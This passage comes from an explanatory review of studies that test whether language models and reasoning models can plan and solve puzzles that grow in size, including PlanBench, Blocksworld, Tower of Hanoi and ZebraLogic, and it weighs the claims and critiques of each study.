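| Stack B on C | The hand holds B, nothing is on C | B is on C |
| Pick up A | A is on the table, nothing is on A, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
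| Stack A on B | The hand holds A, nothing is on B | A is on B, and B is on C |

A plan checker starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order. If an action has a false precondition, the checker rejects the plan. Otherwise, it updates the state and goes on to the next action. At the end, it compares the final state with the goal. VAL, the checker in most of the studies below, does this automatically. It would reject a plan that began with picking up A, because C is on top of A.

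The two parts of the goal also interfere with each other. Someone who clears A and puts it straight onto B achieves half the goal but then has to undo it, because B can't move while A is on top.

Checking a plan of n actions this way has a reasoning depth of n, like following the ball in the cup game. Finding a plan may also require searching through many sequences of actions. Programs called planners search for plans for any problem written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the possible actions, and another lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

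### The first scores

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned such problems into a test for language models. Later studies most often reused its set of 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need at most 16 actions. These problems are small, since five blocks can form only 501 arrangements. The benchmark also includes Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages.

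Both domains come in obfuscated versions. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the fact that a block is on the table becomes "planet". Another version replaces the names with random strings. The prompt still states all the rules, and the change doesn't affect a planner, which never uses the meaning of a name.

In their 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave each model the rules and one solved example:

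| Model | Blocksworld | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1% | not tested | 0% | under 1% |
| InstructGPT-3 | 7% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | under 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 14% | 4% | 2% |

GPT-4's widely quoted average success rate of about 12% includes the obfuscated versions. It solved about a third of the ordinary Blocksworld problems. Of 50 people who were each given one of these ordinary problems, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

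The experimenters also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems, which raised its score from 1% to 20%. They called this a limited effect, although it is a twentyfold improvement from a small training set. When they showed GPT-4 an example that recorded the state before and after every action, its score hardly changed on Blocksworld (36%) but rose from 4% to 9% on the Mystery version.

PlanBench also contains simpler tests, which suggest that searching for a plan wasn't GPT-4's only difficulty. GPT-4 correctly predicted the state after a given sequence of actions, a task that required no planning, 32% of the time. It scored 59% on judging whether a plan was valid and explaining any flaw.

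GPT-4 could often repair a Blocksworld plan when given reliable feedback on its errors. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 Blocksworld problems that it had failed and used the plan validator VAL to identify the errors in each attempt. Within 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of them. If that rate held for all its failures, its overall Blocksworld success rate would rise from 34% to about 88%. On the Mystery version, it solved only 5 of 50 previously failed problems with the same procedure.

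They concluded that GPT-4's successes came from pattern matching rather than reasoning, because reasoning should still work when the names change. The results do show that GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar names. But the study compared it with planners, which are unaffected by names, and tested people only on the ordinary version. Many of those people might also have struggled with the renamed version, whose rules were about attacking and feasting.

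### Teaching a procedure in the prompt

A model might fail because nobody has shown it a good method. Blocksworld has a simple one, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This takes no search and produces a plan at most twice as long as the shortest one.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether models could learn such a method from worked examples. They made the problems even easier: every block started on the table, and the goal was a single stack. A solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems had three to 20. The results table gives the accuracy over 261 problems.

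| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 4% | 19% | 10% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5% | 21% | 10% |
| Example checking each action, for any planning domain | 7% | 15% | 5% |
| Example of the unstack-and-rebuild method | 51% | 37% | 37% |
| Example of stacking from the table only | 59% | 41% | 25% |

Accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, whatever the prompt. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models had matched patterns instead of learning the procedure. Dziri and colleagues found something similar when they trained GPT-3 on written multiplication.

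Their claim about how narrow the examples had to be is weaker. They write that only the narrowest prompt came close to the 59% improvement, but GPT-4 scored 51% with a method that works for every Blocksworld problem. Claude 3 Opus did better with this general method than with the narrow one.

The study also tested whether the failures could come from small errors adding up. The researchers wrote long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit from 1 to 9, so only 118 different calculations could occur. GPT-4 Turbo and four other models got all 118 right when asked separately, but even with the worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo could not reliably simplify long expressions. Stechly and colleagues concluded that accumulating error could not be the cause.

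The separate arithmetic questions didn't measure the relevant error rate, which is the one inside the long task. In a long expression, a step also includes finding the innermost brackets and copying the rest correctly, and a model can make mistakes in either. Sinha and colleagues later found the same gap between single steps and the whole task using running totals.

GPT-4 Turbo did generalise to longer problems on one task in the study, which asked whether a coin was heads up after a series of people each flipped it or left it alone. Its accuracy stayed above 90% until the series reached 31 steps, although the examples it was given were much shorter.

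### The argument that language models cannot plan

Based on results like these, Kambhampati and colleagues claimed in their 2024 position paper that models writing one token at a time can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. They described the models as "n-gram models on steroids", after an older technique that predicts the next word from the few words before it. In their view, a language model is a huge, unreliable memory. It produces a plan by retrieving something that roughly fits the request, and the plan works if it happens to be close enough to one the model has seen.

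Many researchers hoped that models could improve their plans by criticising them, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues replied that this difference helps only a system that computes its answers, and that a system that retrieves them would retrieve its critiques in the same way. They pointed to tests in which GPT-4 tried to colour a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them, and its results got worse when it criticised its own work, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

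They also explained why other groups had reported success. Language models know a lot about planning, and can list what people usually arrange before a wedding, for example. Such a list looks like a plan, but nobody executes it action by action, so nobody notices when one step makes another impossible. Other studies had used tasks whose goals don't interfere with each other, or had a person point out the mistakes.

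Kambhampati and colleagues still thought language models could help with planning. They proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests plans and external checkers reject the faulty ones and send back criticism. Any plan that passes is correct as long as the checkers are correct.

Some of the paper's evidence fits the retrieval account poorly. The paper states that the choice of model makes little difference, but in its own table, scores on ordinary Blocksworld without examples range from 0.5% for Gemini Pro to 59% for Claude 3 Opus. It also allows, as an exception, that models might learn to criticise plans if their training included "corrections data" as well as correct answers. On Mystery Blocksworld, though, every model tested still scored below 5%.

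### o1-preview

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, the early version of o1, on PlanBench within about a week of the model's release. ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model.) In October, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added tests on Logistics. The middle column below gives the best score of any earlier language model in the papers' comparison, where there was one.

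| Test | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 62.6% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% (GPT-4) | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld with random strings | | 37.3% |
| Logistics | | 94% |
| Logistics with random strings | | 52% |

The Mystery score is the most important because every earlier model had some success with ordinary names and almost none with the Mystery names. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the Mystery names back into ordinary ones, it solved only 10% of the problems. o1-preview solved more than half without a dictionary. It can't have memorised the version with random strings from its training data, because those strings were newly generated.

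o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems in ordinary Blocksworld, which had six to 20 blocks and needed plans of 20 to 40 actions. Most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. A constant error rate per action can't explain so steep a drop from its 97.8% on the small problems. Even if those had needed only five actions on average, the implied error rate would have left success above 80% at 40 actions.

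The number of reasoning tokens o1-preview used rose with the length of the plan at first and then levelled off. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that this early version had a cap on those tokens, and noted that a cap might be lowering its scores.

They also made 100 problems impossible by adding a requirement to the goal. o1-preview recognised 27% as impossible, gave an empty plan for 19%, and wrote a full plan for the other 54%. On the random-string version, it recognised only 16% and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. In Blocksworld, any consistent arrangement of blocks is reachable, so the model could have spotted the impossible goals by checking them for contradictions, without searching for a plan.

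Cost was another objection. o1-preview cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a planner that guarantees correct plans, solved every problem in the original set on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

### Competition-sized problems

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested later models on much harder problems, and they added newer models when they revised the paper in 2026. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 actions.

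Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools. VAL checked the result. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. They included Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA, an older planner that many studies use as a baseline.

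The best planner solved 234 of the 360 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245:

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (paint a floor with robots) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
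| Rovers (coordinate planetary rovers) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (push boxes to their places) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20. GPT-5, released four months later, solved 205, one more than the specialised planner LAMA. When the names in the problems were replaced with random strings, GPT-4.1 solved none and GPT-5 solved 152.

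Gemini's lead over the planners depends on the choice of domains, so "rivals", the word in the paper's title, describes the result better than "beats". Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four, and without Childsnack and Spanner it would have trailed 156 to 181. Corrêa and colleagues note that models did especially well in those two domains because plans there repeat the same pattern of actions. Gemini also solved four more Transport problems with random strings as names than with ordinary names, so chance probably moves these scores by a few problems.

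Rovers and Sokoban stayed difficult. Gemini solved about half as many Rovers problems as Scorpion Maidu, and two-thirds as many Sokoban problems. Sokoban may be hard partly because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can leave a box stuck for good. In Blocksworld, by contrast, any mistake can be undone, and unstacking the blocks and rebuilding always works. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often used this method.

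Random strings hide a domain's names but not its structure, and Gemini often identified the disguised problem in its reasoning, for example by noticing that something pushes objects around a grid. It did so consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in the other four domains. If Gemini needed to recognise a domain to solve its problems, its score should have fallen further in the four it didn't recognise. The number of problems it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Gemini may have benefited from familiarity that it didn't mention in its reasoning, but recognition alone can't account for its score.

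GPT-4 in 2023 had failed most problems that needed at most 16 actions. The newer models found several valid plans of more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 for a lift problem. With an error rate of 0.1% per action and no correction, a plan that long would work about 18% of the time, though one success among many attempts doesn't establish the actual error rate.

Gemini wrote much more reasoning when the names were random and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so some of its failures may be due to that limit. On the largest Blocksworld problems, a full running record would never fit, because recording the positions of 477 blocks after each of 1,000 actions takes 477,000 entries. The model has to write down only what changes or use a method that needs little record-keeping.

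*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar effect of unfamiliar names in a smaller reasoning model. When QwQ-32B solved Mystery Blocksworld problems, it typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than for ordinary Blocksworld.

The planners usually needed a few seconds on one processor core for the problems they solved, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and they write that planners still have a decisive advantage there. Language models also don't guarantee that their plans are valid. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary problems, so its user would need a checker to know which plans to trust.

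### Do reasoning models count?

Kambhampati's group responded to o1's success by calling it an "approximate reasoner", in contrast to earlier models, which they called "approximate retrievers". They wrote that o1 was "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". If so, its results don't contradict the claim that language models cannot plan, because o1 is a different kind of system.

What they had written before o1 gives this claim some support. The position paper had already set step-by-step training apart in a footnote, and its remark about corrections data anticipated that a different kind of training might matter. Later results for models without reasoning training also fit the claim fairly well. GPT-4.1, prompted to write out its steps, solved 92% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but only 18% of the Mystery ones, according to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. The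 model also solved none of the 360 obfuscated competition problems.

The reasons Kambhampati and colleagues gave for the claim fit less well. They had thought that taking roughly constant time per token ruled out principled reasoning, and they had also blamed writing one token at a time. Reasoning models still do both, but write more tokens. In 2024 they could only guess at how o1 worked, and suggested that it might explore several lines of reasoning before choosing one. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights and training method became public in January 2025, is a transformer that writes a single chain of thought from beginning to end. It solved 157 of the competition problems, and 93 when the names in them were replaced with random ones.

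They had also counted models' failures after further training or different prompting as evidence against language models. The 2023 study presented fine-tuned GPT-3 as evidence that training helps little, and the position paper cited the failure of chain-of-thought prompts. By the same standard, a model trained by reinforcement learning should still count as a language model when it plans well. Otherwise no result could refute the claim, because any model that planned well would be excluded.

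Some versions of the claim have held up better than others. The models of 2022 to 2024 planned poorly, and did even worse when the names were unfamiliar. But transformers that write one token at a time can plan, so the claim is wrong about the design itself. The advice to pair a model with an external checker has held up best. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam and colleagues added a checker to o1, which improved its results further and ensured that every returned plan was valid.

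Planning also has an in-principle limit that isn't specific to language models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* notes that planning in general is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory bounded by a power of the input length. A transformer that writes polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (P), and most theorists believe that P is smaller than PSPACE. If so, neither such a transformer nor any other polynomial-time planner can solve every planning problem.

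### Finding one plan and surveying the possibilities

Some studies from 2026 still report poor planning. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025, later updated with newer models) found that on average only 3.55 actions of a plan could run before one broke a rule, while the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions. In 58% of the invalid plans, the first action already broke a rule. Choosing the first action doesn't require tracking the state, because the prompt gives the initial state, although Armony and colleagues interpret these errors as a failure to track it. In one of their examples, a plan by Gemma 4 26B begins by picking up a block that isn't on the table, so the mistake concerns the rule for that action. The averages also combine several models and types of prompt, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models.

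*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared planning in advance with acting step by step. It tested four models on 50 problems described in ordinary language, ten of them unsolvable. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable problems when it had to write a complete plan first. When models acted one step at a time, and any impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%.

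Acting step by step shouldn't be harder than writing a full plan first, because a model could read the task, write the whole plan and then carry it out. But the models changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failures came from trying an action whose preconditions weren't met. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025, so the results probably understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

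Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also found that models recognised the unsolvable problems in fewer than 10% of attempts. A planner can solve a problem by finding one plan that works, but to show that a problem has no solution it has to rule out every plan, unless the goal contradicts itself, as it did in the o1 test.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues found evidence that these are separate abilities. They used a benchmark with eight kinds of question about planning problems and 130 questions of each kind. Some are about a single step, such as which facts change after an action. Others are about everything that could happen, such as whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts, called landmarks, must become true at some point in every successful plan. In the three-block example, "the hand holds C" is a landmark because every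 plan has to lift C off A.

The researchers borrowed a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The version that best balanced fit against simplicity has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and two difficulties for each question, b₁ and b₂. The probability of a right answer is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

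where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first factor and 10% on the second gets the question right only 9% of the time.

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers the rules and effects of individual actions. It improved with larger models and with a chain of thought. They call the other structural enumeration, or surveying the states that a problem allows, and it barely changed. In one experiment they gave Qwen3.5-27B a correct list of the reachable states, and in another they let it use notes from earlier attempts.

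| Question | Chain of thought | With the reachable states | With notes from earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this plan valid? | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| What changes after this action? | 76% | 75% | 82% |
| Which actions are possible now? | 39% | 44% | 47% |
| Can this fact become true? | 57% | 70% | 63% |
| Which facts are landmarks? | 54% | 52% | 65% |
| Which actions can ever become possible? | 7% | 10% | 8% |

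When the model had to write a program to list the reachable states itself, its score on judging whether a fact can become true fell to 35%, usually because the program described the problem incorrectly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read such a list but cannot produce one. The table supports this for only one of the three questions about the whole problem, since the list didn't help with landmarks and barely helped with which actions can ever become possible. Notes from earlier attempts improved the landmark score by about 12 points, more than they improved any single-step score, although Huang and colleagues expected such general help to benefit mainly single-step questions.

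The division into two abilities would help explain how a model can produce a valid plan of several hundred actions and still fail to recognise an impossible goal, since repetitive plans mostly require getting each individual step right. But Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the larger models that rival specialised planners have the same weakness.

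## Puzzles of increasing size, and whether reasoning models collapse on them

Once reasoning models could plan, critics looked for a limit on harder problems. They enlarged a puzzle without changing its rules and recorded the size at which a model stopped solving it. In several studies, accuracy dropped to zero over a narrow range of sizes, and some researchers concluded that reasoning models had a fundamental limit too.

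### Logic grids

In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,000 logic-grid puzzles. GPT-4 had mostly failed puzzles of this kind in 2023 once there were four houses. Each puzzle has two to six houses and two to six attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and hobby. A program makes each puzzle by filling in a grid at random, listing true clues about it, and deleting clues as long as the rest still allow only one solution. With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)^M ways to fill in the grid, which is 4 for the smallest puzzles and about 10^17 for the largest.

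The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each model solved completely, grouped by the number of possible grids.

| Model | Under 10^3 | 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^6 to 10^10 | Over 10^10 | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (best of three runs) | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| o1-preview | 98.1% | 88.2% | 59.5% | 17.0% | 71.4% |
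| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |

Lin and colleagues called the decline a "curse of complexity" and thought it pointed to inherent constraints on the models' reasoning. Larger models and repeated attempts both helped mainly on the smaller puzzles. Given 128 tries at each puzzle, GPT-4o solved 69% of all puzzles at least once, but only 7% of those in the largest size group.

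Longer reasoning helped more. o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle, ten times as many as GPT-4o, and more for harder puzzles. The researchers measured difficulty by counting how often Z3, a conventional solver, hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. o1-preview wrote roughly 400 tokens per contradiction on puzzles with fewer than 20, but its output levelled off beyond 30. Lin and colleagues suggested that it might have reached its maximum reasoning capacity, though a cap set by OpenAI could also explain the levelling off.

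Later models did much better on the same puzzles. According to *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026), the top entry on the official leaderboard in June 2026 was o3-mini, a model from January 2025, which solved 91.7% at high reasoning effort. Even if all 83 of the 1,000 puzzles it missed were among the 200 largest, it solved 58% of that group, compared with 42.5% for o1. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* page, which collects scores from elsewhere, lists 97.3% for a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters. If that score counts whole puzzles, the model solved at least 86% of the 200 largest.

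These scores are weak evidence of how models would do on puzzles with seven or eight houses, and developers can generate any number of similar puzzles for training. Small changes to the puzzles may also affect accuracy. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), o3-mini solved only 42% of 4 × 5 grids with five red herrings among the clues, although its reasoning effort may have differed from the leaderboard run.

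### Discs, checkers, boats and blocks

The study that drew the most attention was *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple. It used four puzzles whose solutions a simulator could check move by move.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Checker Jumping has red and blue checkers in a line with one empty space between the colours. The two colours must trade places, and each checker can only slide forward or jump over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld with room for only three stacks.

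| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Where the reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n discs | 2^n − 1 | From 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, n of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | Around 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | 11 for three pairs | Around 3 pairs |
| Blocks, n blocks | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that don't reason at length before answering. They also tested o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The non-reasoning versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones.

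The reasoning models at first wrote more as the puzzles grew. Near the size where they began to fail, they wrote less, although most were far below the token limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same sizes. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

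### What survived the objections

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and blamed the design of the experiments. At about ten tokens per move, the final answer alone takes some 10,000 tokens for 10 discs, 41,000 for 12, 82,000 for 13 and 328,000 for 15. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't print a solution for 13 discs, however well it reasons.

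The token budget does limit the models, but only from 13 discs. They were already failing at eight, where the answer takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models misjudge how many tokens they have and stop early. In one replication that Lawsen cites, a model broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked for a program that prints the 15-disc solution, and several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Those models clearly knew the method, so the dispute is about whether they could carry it out themselves.

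Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version in November 2025. They dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight discs. A model that had only run out of space for its answer would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves.

The original study's River Crossing results held up less well. Some of its puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These puzzles have no solution, but the study counted the models as failing them. The revision leaves these cases out and keeps the failures at three pairs, where a solution exists.

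*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable crossings. Any number of pairs can cross if the boat holds at least four people, but a boat for k people, where k is two or three, can manage at most 2k − 1 pairs. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings but follows an easy routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and so on. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had collapsed. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, although those solutions are much shorter than the one for 100 pairs.

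On Tower of Hanoi, the replication supports Apple's conclusion. The researchers asked Gemini for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached, so it never had to print a long answer. In ten trials per size, it still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs and often moving discs back and forth without making progress.

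Effort also fell when each request asked for only a few moves, with Gemini spending fewer tokens per request on the largest Hanoi puzzles. Dalton had seen models write less on long multiplication too. So the models aren't just avoiding a long list. But training can change a tendency to give up, and Goedecke, a blogger who tried some of Apple's prompts on DeepSeek-R1, objected that the size at which models give up may not be fixed.

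### Why accuracy falls so suddenly

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves in Tower of Hanoi, so a constant error rate per move still produces a sudden collapse in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles and none with nine discs. If the model never corrected its mistakes, the 18% success rate implies an error rate of about 0.67% per move. The table shows what error rates of 0.67% and 0.1% predict for other sizes.

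| Discs | Moves | Success with 0.67% error per move | Success with 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 43% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% |

At nine discs, the higher rate predicts less than one success in 25 attempts, so a new kind of failure isn't needed to explain why R1 had none. The early mistakes that Shojaee and colleagues found also fit a constant error rate. At 1% per move, the first mistake typically comes by about move 70, whether the full solution has 255 moves or 4,095.

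Shojaee and colleagues argued against this explanation by making R1 always choose its most likely token, which removes the randomness of sampling. R1 then failed at eight discs instead of nine. But a model can still make mistakes without random sampling, because its most likely token is sometimes wrong.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separated answer length from puzzle size. The models always got 10 discs and had to give only the first c moves. The discs had scrambled labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the curve matched a formula for small random errors that accumulate.

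This matters for Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), who treat the suddenness of a collapse as evidence in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They reasoned beforehand that a model following an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one relying on heuristics should collapse. They then tested six models on nine puzzles, including Apple's first three, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some size that depended on the puzzle. But their own formula for Tower of Hanoi, p^(2^n − 1), where p is the accuracy per move and n is the number of disks, predicts a collapse even for a model that follows the algorithm but occasionally makes a mistake.

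The six models ranged from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was a year old when the study appeared in April 2026, to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which were fairly new. Their context windows, which have to hold both the reasoning and the answer, ran from 128,000 tokens to about a million. A 15-disc Hanoi solution would overflow three of the six windows. The study shows that newer models still fail on large enough puzzles, but we can't tell from a collapse alone whether they lack an algorithm.

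A constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with 10. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that errors can also cluster on particular moves. They gave models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move per call, supplying only the current position. Most moves caused almost no errors, but on a few "hard steps" the model was wrong more than half the time. These steps appeared at 12 checkers of each colour for o4-mini and at 15 for GPT-5.2, both at low reasoning effort. A majority vote doesn't help on these steps because most of the votes are wrong. The hard steps differed from model to model, so they don't seem to come from the puzzle itself.

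Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by making the model look ahead. When its repeated answers for a move disagreed, they had it predict eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before, and took a vote among the predictions. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of the puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. The model produced every move, but a program split up the work and counted the votes, so the result isn't comparable to a model writing one long answer.

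Their prompt also differed from Apple's, which gave pseudocode for Checker Jumping that doesn't say which move to make. The pseudocode tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to do the whole search. Shojaee and colleagues added this experiment because critics thought that models already knew the Hanoi algorithm and so gained nothing from seeing it again. The Checker Jumping result can't rebut that criticism, because a brute-force search algorithm isn't much help either.

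The closest recent evidence on the blocks puzzle is the planning study by Corrêa and colleagues, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the competition-sized Blocksworld problems. Apple's version is harder than a Blocksworld problem of the same size. It allows only three stacks, so a model can't first spread all the blocks out on the table, and its prompt asked for the fewest possible moves, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. There seem to be no published results on Apple's exact puzzles for the leading models of late 2026.

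### Nineteen to thirty-one steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) estimates the ceiling numerically. In its main task, the model gets 8, 12 or 16 items in scrambled order and has to list swaps of neighbouring items that produce a target order. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that works. Any valid list counts, so a solver can avoid search by moving each item to its place one swap at a time. For twelve models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell to 50% at a depth between 19 and 31. On problems deeper than 20, the models scored 17% to 42% on their own and 76% to 94% with access to a search program.

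Guo and colleagues describe GPT-4o's decline with an error rate that rises along the chain, 0.02 + 0.001d at step d. The probability of m steps without an error is then at most

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1)),

which reaches 50% at about 22 steps. The formula fits GPT-4o's accuracy at depth 10 (78%) and depth 30 (34%), and a rising error rate agrees with what Sinha and colleagues found for running totals. But both numbers in it come from fitting the data. If better training made them ten times smaller, the same formula would put the 50% point at about 99 steps. For the ceiling to be architectural, something about the transformer would have to keep those numbers from falling.

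The evidence for that is thin. Guo and colleagues calculate that the attention heads in one layer could distinguish far more states than the task needs, so total capacity isn't the constraint. They propose that attention spreads over more text as the chain grows, but the spreading they measured accounts for only about a tenth of the rise in errors. The ceiling was higher in wider networks, but that trend is based on four models, and the number of parameters predicts the ceiling at least as well. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked examples, which raised its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. That is a failure of one training method on one small model, much like the GPT-3 experiments of 2023.

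The reasoning models also ran at medium effort, so Guo and colleagues treat their results as lower bounds. Typical response times ranged from 3 to 21 seconds across models, which leaves little time for a long chain of thought. Guo and colleagues blame extended reasoning for the failures, yet accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning.

A ceiling built into the architecture should also show up on other tasks. Apple's study, which included two of the same models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, reports accuracy above 50% on Hanoi puzzles of around 100 moves. He and colleagues' small transformers tracked 128 rearrangements without error by writing each one down, which already refutes a universal limit of 31 steps on exact state tracking.

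Another paper titled *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), subtitled "Impossibility Results as Design Specifications for Trustworthy AI Systems", argues outright that the limit is architectural and that training can't move it, because no amount of data changes a network's width or number of layers. But error rates also depend on the weights, which training does change. This paper defines the horizon as the depth up to which the chance of error per step stays below one half, and also gives a range of 19 to 31. The two definitions don't match. If GPT-4o's fitted error rate kept rising linearly, it would reach one half at step 480.

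### Deeper problems or more work

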